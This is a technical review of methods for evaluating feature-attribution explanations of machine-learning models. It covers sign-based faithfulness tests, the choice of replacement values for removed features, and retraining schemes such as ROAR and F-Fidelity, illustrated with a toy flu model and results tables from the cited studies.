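Truthfulness assumes that a feature's effect runs steadily in one direction, at least nearby. The flu model breaks this assumption if its features can take any value. Raising x1 from (1, 1, 1) raises the model's output, but lowering it changes nothing. If a nonzero score counts as right only when the output moves, a positive score for x1 fails when x1 goes down, a score of zero fails when it goes up, and a negative score fails in both directions. The same is true of x2, so no explanation can get more than one of the three features right.

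This may be common in real networks. On the hurricane images, even the combined method failed on 11.7 of 29.7 regions. It had four lists to choose from, which would usually include both signs, so many of those regions probably have effects that neither a positive nor a negative score describes.

A different problem is that Shapley values can fail the truthfulness test even when the model is linear. Suppose a bank's model adds 0.1 to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of income. The average income is $3,000, and this applicant earns $2,000. Her income gets a Shapley value of −0.1, which correctly shows that it puts her below the average applicant. If she earns $200 more, her score rises by 0.02. The test counts the Shapley value as untruthful because a negative value is supposed to mean that her score falls when her income rises.

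The Shapley value here measures the feature's contribution, but truthfulness tests it as if it were a slope. Integrated gradients can fail in the same way when a feature's value is below its starting point. This may explain some of the method's errors on the credit card data, where Mollas and colleagues scaled the features to between −1 and 1. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) finds that gradients, by contrast, give a linear effect about the same score whatever the feature's value, so they can't show how much the feature contributed.

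Shapley values do guarantee a weaker property, which *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) calls average individual monotonicity. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature can't get a negative score when its value is above the baseline. But the loan applicant wants to infer the model's behavior from the score, and a positive Shapley value doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would help.

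Mollas and colleagues recognise that SHAP doesn't assume a steady effect, but argue that users will read its scores as if it did. That is a good reason to run the test on explanations meant to help people decide what to change. A Shapley value that fails the test is a poor guide to action, but it may still accurately describe how the prediction differs from the average.

### The Faithfulness Violation Test

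Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check signs in a simpler way. Their test finds the feature whose score is largest in absolute value, removes it, and measures the fall in the model's confidence. A violation occurs if

(score of the top feature) × (fall in confidence when it is removed) < 0

A positive score counts as a violation if removing the feature makes the model more confident. The reported figure is the percentage of inputs with a violation.

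They tested nine methods on nine data sets, and every method had some violations. Raw attention weights were among the worst. These weights are always positive, so they can't mark a word that counts against the prediction. Multiplying them by their gradients helped a great deal. To find out why, Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only the gradient's sign or only its size:

| Scores | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
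|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

They take these results as a sign that it is important for a method to distinguish positive from negative effects. But the last row contains no negative scores, and it has slightly fewer violations than the row above it. Much of the improvement must therefore come from putting a different feature at the top.

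Other metrics mostly fail to detect these errors. When Liu and colleagues grouped explanations by how often they had violations, the groups scored very similarly on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two other measures. The researchers suggest this is because those measures remove or keep many features at a time, which can hide one wrong sign on a top-ranked feature.

The violation test is fairer to Shapley values than truthfulness is. Replacing the bank applicant's income with the average raises her score, which agrees with income's negative Shapley value. But the test checks only one feature and doesn't count an unchanged output as a violation. On the flu model, A and B both pass, and so does (0.3, 0.3, −0.1), because the test doesn't check the headache.

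## What to put in place of a removed feature

Few models accept an input with a feature missing. An image network that takes 224 by 224 pixels needs a number for every pixel, and the flu model needs a 0 or a 1 for every sign. So a removal test has to replace the feature with some other value, which many papers call the baseline. In the flu model, setting x1 to 0 means that the patient said they had no fever, rather than that nobody asked about it.

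The replacement value can change which feature looks more important, even in a linear model. For example, the model f(x) = x1 + 2·x2 outputs 5 at the input (3, 1).

| Replacement values | Fall when x1 goes | Fall when x2 goes | Deletion area, x1 first | Deletion area, x2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.25 |

An explanation that ranks x1 first therefore wins with (0, 0) and loses with (2, 0). Both rows are correct, because the input is the same but the starting point differs.

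### Inputs unlike the training data

Greying out part of a photograph also gives a neural network an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in its training data. Training does little to determine how the network responds to such inputs, so its score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because useful information is missing.

The replacement can also add information. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, describe a network that tells black cats from white cats. Setting some of a black cat's pixels to zero turns them black, which may make the network more confident that the cat is black. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls such false evidence "spoofing", to distinguish it from the loss of a feature's information.

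Gomez and colleagues plotted a bird classifier's internal representations of images during deletion and insertion runs to see how soon they diverged from those of unaltered images. Once 40% of an image was masked, its representation was already far from those of 500 unaltered test images. The representations of blurred images also diverged, but less.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how the choice of replacement can affect a comparison of methods. They used breast MRI scans to run deletion tests on a vision transformer, a network that cuts images into patches and uses attention to combine them. They covered patches with a "black" or "white" far outside the range of brightness in the scans, or with the lowest brightness in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes the network ignore a patch, so no replacement is needed. The table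 gives the deletion areas for three of their six methods and for a random order.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as a random order, but with attention masking every method clearly beat random. Which of Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came first also changed, but this matters much less because the gaps between them are tiny. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so a more accurate one might give different results.

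Attention masking works only for models that process an input in separate pieces. *READ* (2026) takes a similar approach to video, with one test that fills removed regions with the clip's average and another that drops them from the sequence. A network trained only on complete inputs may still respond abnormally to one with missing pieces.

### Two models that agree on every real patient

Suppose again that the clinic's patients report a fever exactly when the nurse measures one. Give the flu model m a twin that uses the smaller of x1 and x2 instead of the larger:

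twin(x) = 0.1 + 0.6·min(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3

Every real patient has equal values of x1 and x2, so the maximum and minimum of the two are also equal, and both models give the same score. Deleting x1 from (1, 1, 1) produces (0, 1, 1), which no patient has. The score from m stays at 0.9, while the twin's drops by 0.6 to 0.3.

One can defend this result as a discovery, because the models are different functions. m needs only one sign of fever and the twin needs both, and the next patient may be the first with one sign but not the other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) similarly argues that changing either body mass index (BMI) or weight without the other gives unrealistic people, but helps with debugging because it shows which of the two the model uses.

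The opposing view is that the fall of 0.6 comes from an input that never occurs, so it isn't evidence of how the twin has treated anyone. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a more careful version of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether strangeness or lost information caused a fall, because for one trained model it is clear that changing the features changed the score. They object instead that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from data, while on unfamiliar inputs the scores also depend on accidents such as the random seed.

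Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The test replaces the word with a "missing" marker that never appears in the training data. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the marker, and the training data didn't determine that output. The twins have the same problem. Nothing in the clinic's records favours max over min, so the seed might decide which one a network learns. The fall of 0.6 would still be true of the twin, but a poor guide to what the twin learned from the records.

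One way to avoid impossible inputs is to draw the replacement from values that occur with the remaining features. If x2 is 1, then x1 must also be 1, so removing x1 doesn't change either model's output. Shapley values computed this way are the same for both twins, and equal (0.15, 0.15, 0.1) if half the patients have a fever and, independently, half have a headache.

The surrogate g₁, which does not use the measured fever, gets the same three numbers. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect on real health records. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years without giving it BMI, and the conditional method still gave BMI some of the credit because BMI is correlated with features the model did use. That could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using a stand-in for a feature it isn't supposed to have,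 but it would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses.

Sarpong and Commey cite researchers on both sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking the correlations between features for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer to respect them in risk management. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to both options, because respecting the correlations requires another model of how the features are related, and breaking them produces out-of-distribution inputs.

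Chen and colleagues think the right replacement for a removed feature depends on the purpose. For a loan model, they changed each applicant's top-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the rankings ignored correlations between features. This result was almost certain in advance, because the test also ignores correlations when it changes features. In a more informative example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and rankings that respected correlations found more of the 40. But finding more of the genes that affect the response doesn't show that a ranking is more faithful to the model.

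### Grey for deletion, blur for insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues knew that replacement values could create false evidence. If an insertion test uncovers an oval region on a plain background, a classifier may label the image a balloon. Starting from a blurred copy of the photograph reduces this risk, because the uncovered regions don't have sharp edges.

RISE uses a constant value for deletion because the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. Blurring a small region often has little effect, since a good classifier can work out the missing detail from the surroundings and from what survives the blur.

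The balloon example is a good reason to avoid hard edges, but replacing deleted pixels with a constant value creates hard edges too. Blur also gave every method a higher insertion score, but that doesn't make blur more accurate. A replacement value that fools the classifier quickly may do so because it looks unnatural.

### Eleven replacement values compared

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a replacement value should remove the information in the region it covers and keep the image close to the network's training data. The paper measures removal by how far the network's raw outputs fall, and closeness by the distance between the network's internal representations of the altered image and the nearest training image.

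They tested 11 replacements on ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs:

- single colours (zero, a random colour, and the data set's mean or median)
- random noise of two kinds
- the image's own average colour, or its own pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- versions of the image with part of its frequency content scrambled.

None of the replacements met both requirements. Those that removed the most information also pushed images furthest from the training data. Some weren't neutral inputs, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of the replacement.

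The ranking of explanation methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement value, so someone could choose a value that favours a particular method. The insertion ranking was much steadier on ResNet50. Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because on average 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it favours methods that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score came from images still close to the original. Fel and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring deletion.

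Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area doesn't solve the problem either. Rankings of twelve methods by this difference also changed across ten replacements. Schinagl and colleagues average their results over black, the mean colour and blur. This makes a ranking depend less on any one replacement, but it still depends on which three they chose.

Picard and colleagues use linear models to show that the instability arises because the best deletion order depends on the replacement. If the replacement is zero, the best order ranks features by weight times value, as gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE all do. If the test instead adds noise between 0 and 1, they conclude that the best order ranks features by weight alone, as plain gradients do. For the model x1 + 2·x2 at (3, 1), weight times value puts x1 first, while weight alone puts x2 first.

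Their proof for noise has a sign error. Adding noise between 0 and 1 raises each feature, which raises the output if the weight is positive, so starting with the largest weight gives the highest deletion area, not the lowest. The claim is correct if one subtracts the noise. Either way, the feature's value no longer affects the best order, so their general point holds.

Their proposed remedy is an image that looks empty to the network. They start with an image whose frequencies have the average strengths found in the data set. They then adjust the phases, which control where the patterns fall, until the activations just before the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible:

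φ* = the phases φ that minimise ‖h(image(φ))‖²

Here h is the list of those activations. Each network needs its own image, which then serves as the replacement for every photograph.

This replacement gave a better trade-off between the two requirements than the other 11. But it was bound to do well on information removal, because an image with no activations before the last layer leaves only that layer's constant terms in the output. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A better trade-off doesn't yet show that the resulting rankings of explanation methods are more accurate.

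### Filling a hole from its neighbours

Replacing removed pixels with a constant value can also reveal the answer through the shape of the filled area, a problem that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and the explanation correctly marks the object. Painting the object grey leaves a grey patch on the side where it was.

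To measure the leak, they trained a network to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using only the masks. A mask records which pixels an explanation selected, but not their values. With masks from one explanation method, the network was almost 80% accurate, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the whole photographs.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the altered image x′,

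I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information in the altered image about the class. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask, and this is the part a test should measure. I(C; M) is what the mask's shape reveals about the class. I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would add for someone who has seen the altered image. If the fill is a constant grey, that person can already see the mask, so this last term is zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask's shape.

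A network can use the leak only if it has learned to get information from masks, so the finding mostly concerns tests that retrain the model on altered images. The nearest equivalent for a model that isn't retrained is the oval region that looks like a balloon.

Their remedy, ROAD (short for "remove and debias"), makes the mask harder to see by estimating each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour gets a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one gets 1/12. If one direct neighbour has a brightness of 0.3 and the other seven neighbours have 0.6, the missing pixel gets 2.1/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.55. When two adjacent pixels are both missing, each estimate depends on the other, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise.

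Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. On CIFAR-10, without retraining, the rank correlation between the two was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with ROAD. Evaluating one method took 18 seconds with a constant fill, 33 seconds with ROAD, and 65 minutes with a test that retrains the network.

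Hiding the mask can't fully explain the better agreement. Rong and colleagues also tried a GAN, a type of neural network that generates realistic images, and its fills were the hardest to detect. If visible masks were the main cause of the disagreement, the GAN should have given the most consistent rankings, but its correlation was −0.07.

ROAD's improvement also did not carry over to Food-101, a set of larger photographs, where the correlation without retraining fell from 0.32 with a constant fill to −0.03 with ROAD. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves on this data set are very close together, so small differences can reorder them. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable. The flu model supports this, since its best deletion order differs from its best insertion order.

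### Filling a hole with a diffusion model

Zhu and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. Their test, FUD, works as follows:

1. Keep the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, and replace the rest with noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise gradually. After each step, copy the kept pixels back in so that they don't change.
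3. During the last 5% of the steps, also push the picture away from the predicted class, using the gradient of the model under test. This should stop the generator from inventing new evidence for that class.
4. Record the model's score for the finished picture.
5. Repeat with fewer pixels kept. A good explanation keeps the score high for longer.

In the final steps, the direction of change for the filled pixels is

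∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

where P(x) is how likely the picture is among real ones and P(y | x) is the model's probability for the class y. Zhu and colleagues leave out the last term at first because the model's gradients mean little while the picture is still mostly noise.

They tested how realistic the altered images were with a standard detector of out-of-distribution inputs. The table shows how well the detector told altered images from real ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

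| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Infidelity | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD's pictures were the hardest to detect, but the detector still did better than guessing. On ResNet-50, ROAD came close to FUD using only a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. FUD takes about 4 seconds per image with the 100 diffusion steps that Zhu and colleagues used, or 0.4 seconds with 10, while setting pixels to zero takes almost no time.

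FUD also changes which explanation methods look best. BIG and ISA in the next table are newer gradient-based methods.

| Method | FUD (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.354 | 0.436 | 0.085 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.313 | 0.345 | 0.053 |
| Plain gradients | 0.283 | 0.315 | 0.069 |
| ISA | 0.232 | 0.568 | 0.101 |

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven methods, and ISA came first on insertion but tenth on FUD. They trust FUD's ranking more, partly because the model's confidence falls more smoothly under FUD. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, a measure of how steadily confidence falls (1 means that it never rises) went from 0.22 to 0.69 under FUD. But smoothness is weak evidence of accuracy, because even with the best deletion order, the flu model's output stays flat for a step and then drops suddenly.

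FUD has no version that removes the important features. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons: keeping only the unimportant parts of a picture is often uninformative, and the push away from the class would amplify adversarial effects, in which small changes make a network misclassify a picture without altering what a person sees. FUD applies the same push when it keeps the important features, so some of the fall in score there may also come from the push rather than the missing pixels.

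### Whether a realistic fill removes anything

Zhu and colleagues also see it as an advantage that FUD's pictures stay close to the original photographs. But a fill that restores the original content defeats the purpose of a removal test. In Rong and colleagues' experiments, the classifier was more accurate with more realistic fills. When they removed the half of the pixels that one method ranked highest, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 14.7% with a constant fill, 45.6% with ROAD and 66.6% with the GAN. The difference probably comes partly from the strangeness of the filled images and partly from restored content, but the accuracies alone can't separate the two.

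Picard and colleagues argue against using generators, with the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. When the test removes the snow that a faithful explanation marks, the generator fills the gap with snow again because the rest of the scene is snowy, and the classifier's score hardly changes. If the test removes the animal instead, the generator may fill that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier was using. They also show two masks, one of scattered pixels and one with a clear structure, from which a generator produced almost the same picture, so both explanations would get the same deletion score.

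If the rest of the picture implies snow, the removed snow gave the classifier no information that it couldn't have got elsewhere. The same is true of x1 in the clinic's records when a fill restores it from x2. This finding describes what the region adds to the rest of the picture, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the region, which this classifier does.

FUD tries to keep the snow from coming back by pushing the picture away from the predicted class. But the push starts late, when a diffusion model has usually settled the main contents of a picture, so it may affect the snow's texture more than whether snow appears. Starting earlier would mean relying on the classifier's gradients while the picture is still mostly noise.

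Sometimes a practical question determines the replacement value. A clinic might want to know what would happen if the nurse's thermometer broke. If a broken thermometer reads as no fever, the right replacement value is 0, even if the resulting input resembles no patient in the records.

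## Retraining or tuning the model for missing features

When a model has never seen inputs with missing features, researchers can look for a better replacement value or train a model on such inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took the second approach in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the first network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

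Their test is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network, and compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest scores with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better, because it means that the removed pixels held information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere.
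5. Repeat for other shares of pixels, and compare the results with those from removing pixels at random.

### How the methods did against random removal

Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (food photographs). They built 18 kinds of importance score from gradients, integrated gradients and guided backprop, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. As a second control, they used a filter that finds edges without using any model.

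They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ImageNet when only a tenth of the pixels were left.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradients | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
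| Guided backprop | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad of gradients | 10.4 | 53.4 |

In the removal test, the three basic methods did worse than a random ranking on all three data sets, except that guided backprop did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

In the last column, by contrast, all three basic methods beat the random ranking, and VarGrad came last. Hooker and colleagues gave the keeping test little weight because it separated the methods less clearly, but the two columns together help explain the poor removal results. When pixels were ranked by gradients, a network learned more from either the top tenth (67.6%) or the bottom tenth (66.8%) than from a random tenth. The bottom tenth contains the most negative scores, so large scores of either sign seem to mark informative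 pixels. The removal test leaves the pixels with large negative scores in the picture. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, which removes the signs, all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may succeed partly because of the shape of their maps. These two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels, which a network can guess from their neighbours. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed maps without using the model or the data. This processing couldn't add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier maps did better on three data sets, and ROAD, which fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, had the same bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports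 a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing the paper's own maps brought them level with Grad-CAM.

### The new model may use different features

ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one being explained. To see how this can go wrong, suppose the clinic uses the earlier surrogate g₁(x) = 0.1 + 0.6·x1 + 0.2·x3 as its model. This model ignores the measured fever, x2, which again always matches the reported fever, x1. Half the patients have a fever and, independently, half have a headache. The scores match the actual flu rates, so 70% of the patients with a score of 0.7 have flu. At a threshold of 0.5, the model is right 80% of the time.

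A correct explanation ranks the features x1, x3, x2. A false one could put the ignored feature first and rank them x2, x1, x3.

| Ranking | Features removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | x1 | 50% | 80% |
| Correct | x1, x3 | 50% | 80% |
| False | x2 | 80% | 80% |
| False | x2, x1 | 50% | 60% |

Without x1, the original model predicts "no flu" for everyone. A retrained model uses x2 instead and is just as accurate, so x1 looks unimportant even though the original model relied on it more than on any other feature. After two removals, the false ranking scores better than the true one, because following it removes both signs of fever and leaves only the headache.

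Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundant features can hide a loss. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the original model used the removed features, while unchanged accuracy is ambiguous. The clinic example shows that the worse explanation can cause the larger fall and so score better. Their argument is safer when features have no close substitutes, but pixels have many: retraining on a random tenth of them still gave 63.5% accuracy.

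They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16. With the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless features first, accuracy after retraining stayed level until all 12 had been removed. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. So retraining corrects a real error, but it means testing a different model.

### Recomputing the explanation after each removal

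Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, changed ROAR to deal with substitutes. Their version, Recursive ROAR, removes a tenth of the words, retrains the model, explains the new model, and uses that explanation to choose the next tenth. In the clinic example, it would remove x1 and then x2, because the retrained model would rely on x2. Accuracy would then fall to 60%, as it should when no sign of fever is left. On the artificial data from the ROAR paper, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the result for the true ranking, but ordinary ROAR did not.

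They summarise each run in one number:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word masked)

The curves plot performance against the share of words masked. RACU is 100% if performance drops immediately to the fully masked level, and zero or less if the explanation does no better than random. The table gives results for three of the eight data sets. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In bAbI-3, it answers questions about artificial stories, and each answer requires information from three sentences. The LSTM is a small recurrent network with attention, and RoBERTa is a larger pretrained language model.

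| Method | Film reviews, LSTM | Film reviews, RoBERTa | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | bAbI-3, LSTM | bAbI-3, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.8 | – | 36.5 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Gradients | 3.1 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 50.7 | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Gradient × input | 28.4 | 16.9 | −10.7 | 41.0 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 | −13.9 | 56.7 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients had the best result on SNLI for one model and the worst for the other. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general, and that integrated gradients rarely justify needing roughly fifty times as much computation as plain gradients. On long medical records, which repeat a lot of information, gradients beat random removal only with the recursive step, in which Madsen and colleagues recomputed them after each removal.

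The recursive version moves even further from the original model, because each new explanation describes a different network. In the clinic, the second step shows that the retrained model uses x2, which g₁ never did. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a type of model rather than a particular model.

### How removal can give away the answer

The previous section described a network that recognised photographs from the masks alone. Madsen and colleagues explain how the same leak can arise with words. Suppose that 60 of 100 positive reviews contain the word "and", compared with 40 of 100 negative ones. A classifier that saw only this word would be right 60% of the time. If an explanation method marks "and" as important only in the positive reviews, the test deletes it only from those. Every review that still contains "and" is then negative. A retrained classifier can label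 those 40 as negative and the rest as positive, and be right on 140 of 200, or 70%, even though the test removed an informative word.

The leak occurs because the tests use explanations of the score for the correct label, so the choice of words to remove depends on that label. Explaining the predicted label would avoid this, but removing the evidence for a wrong prediction could then improve accuracy. Madsen and colleagues argue that leaks can only make a method look less faithful than it is. Leaks can still distort comparisons, because they can make a more faithful method score below a less faithful one. Recursive ROAR can limit the leak by removing "and" from the negative reviews in the next round, if the new explanation marks it as important.

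Retraining is also slow. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods with five different shares of the pixels altered and three runs each. These 120 training runs were too many for ImageNet, so the paper uses the much smaller photographs of CIFAR-10. Every training example also needs an explanation, which rules out slow methods such as SHAP on large data sets.

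### Negative scores and the case for keeping features

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues compare tests that retrain the model with tests that don't, and ask why respected methods so often score worse than random after retraining. They trace much of this to information that remains after the removal, especially in features with negative scores. In their example, ROAR removes the 90% of pixels with the highest scores from a photograph of a kite. Many of the remaining pixels have negative scores and lie on the kite, so a new network can still recognise it.

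A negative score on the kite may be correct. Suppose two classes have equal raw outputs, and so a probability of 50% each. A feature then raises the first class's raw output by 1 and the second's by 2. The feature supports both classes, but the first class's probability falls to 1/(1 + e), or 27%, because the second's output rose more. An explanation of that probability should give the feature a negative score.

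Cai and colleagues also offer a proof that such features become more informative during ROAR. If a feature is the main evidence for another class and weaker evidence for this one, ROAR removes it from the other class's images but leaves it in this one's. This leak occurs in many cases but is not guaranteed. The proof in the 2025 version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* uses an approximation that can fail when many images lose the feature. For example, with three equally common classes, a feature might appear in every image of the second class, a tenth of the first and none of the third. Removing it from the second class makes it certain evidence for the first, but so rare that its information about the first class falls from 0.125 to 0.055 bits.

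They suggest two repairs. One is to remove features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. The other is to keep the top features and retrain, which Hooker and colleagues had set aside. To save time, they tune the model being explained instead of retraining it. In the fastest version, KAFT-C, only the last layer changes. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is 100 times faster than full retraining. Freezing the other layers also keeps the test closer to the original model, because those layers can't learn to use new features.

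The next table combines the two repairs. It gives the area between the accuracy curve for keeping the top features and the curve for removing the features with the largest scores, after tuning the last layer. A larger area is better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, SwinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
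| Integrated gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | – | – | – | 30.1 | 30.1 |

On the first three data sets, all three methods did worse than random under ROAR, and their order changed between data sets. In the new tests, integrated gradients came first each time. Cai and colleagues had expected this order on theoretical grounds and take it as a sign that the tests work. That is weak support, since nobody knows the true order. Integrated gradients may also have an advantage because it starts from the same replacement value that the test uses.

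On SwinT, a vision transformer, integrated gradients performed about the same as a random ranking. This time, Cai and colleagues blame the method rather than the test. One possible cause is that effects cancel. For example, the function (x1 − x2)² is flat along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients along that line gives both features a score of zero. The explanation is plausible, and adding noise did restore the method's performance. But if researchers can blame the test for a surprising result in one experiment and the method in another, the results can't show which is at fault.

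### Tuning once, with random masks

*F-Fidelity* avoids training on masks that come from an explanation. It works as follows:

1. Copy the model and tune the copy on inputs with up to 10% of their features masked at random.
2. Take the explanation's top features, and mask a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
3. Record how far the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over 50 random draws. A larger fall is better.
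4. Do the same with the features outside the top set, where a smaller fall is better.

For an image with 1,000 pixels, the test masks at most 100 at a time. If the explanation's top set has 100 pixels, the test masks 50 of them at a time. If it has 400, half would be 200, so the test masks only 100. The test therefore never masks more pixels at once than tuning did. Because the tuning masks are random, the copy can't learn to predict the label from their pattern.

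The paper checks the metric against a ranking known in advance. It mixes a good explanation with increasing amounts of noise, from 0% to 100%, so the versions with less noise should rank higher. The table shows how well the removal half of each metric recovered this order for a ResNet, where 1 means the exact order and −1 the exact reverse. Neither plain removal nor R-Fidelity tunes the model, but R-Fidelity masks random parts of the top set.

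| Explanation and data | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row, but its 0.26 for LayerCAM is poor. ROAR ranked the noisier Grad-CAM maps above the cleaner ones on both data sets. The paper suggests leaked labels or incomplete training as causes. ROAR's bias toward blurry maps can't explain this ranking, because noise makes a map less smooth. When the metrics kept the top features instead of removing them, all four recovered the order exactly in every row.

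The benefit depended on the kind of data. On film reviews, an LSTM was 79.8% accurate with a tenth of the words masked and 82.5% accurate on complete reviews. Plain removal already recovered the exact order there. The paper therefore recommends simpler metrics for models that stay accurate when features are missing.

Ranking versions of one explanation by how much noise they contain is a sensible but easy check. People usually want to compare different methods, which this check doesn't do. The check also assumes that the original explanation was good, since noise would do little harm to a useless one.

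Evaluating two explanation methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 seconds with ROAR. Each additional method would add about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and 3,700 with ROAR.

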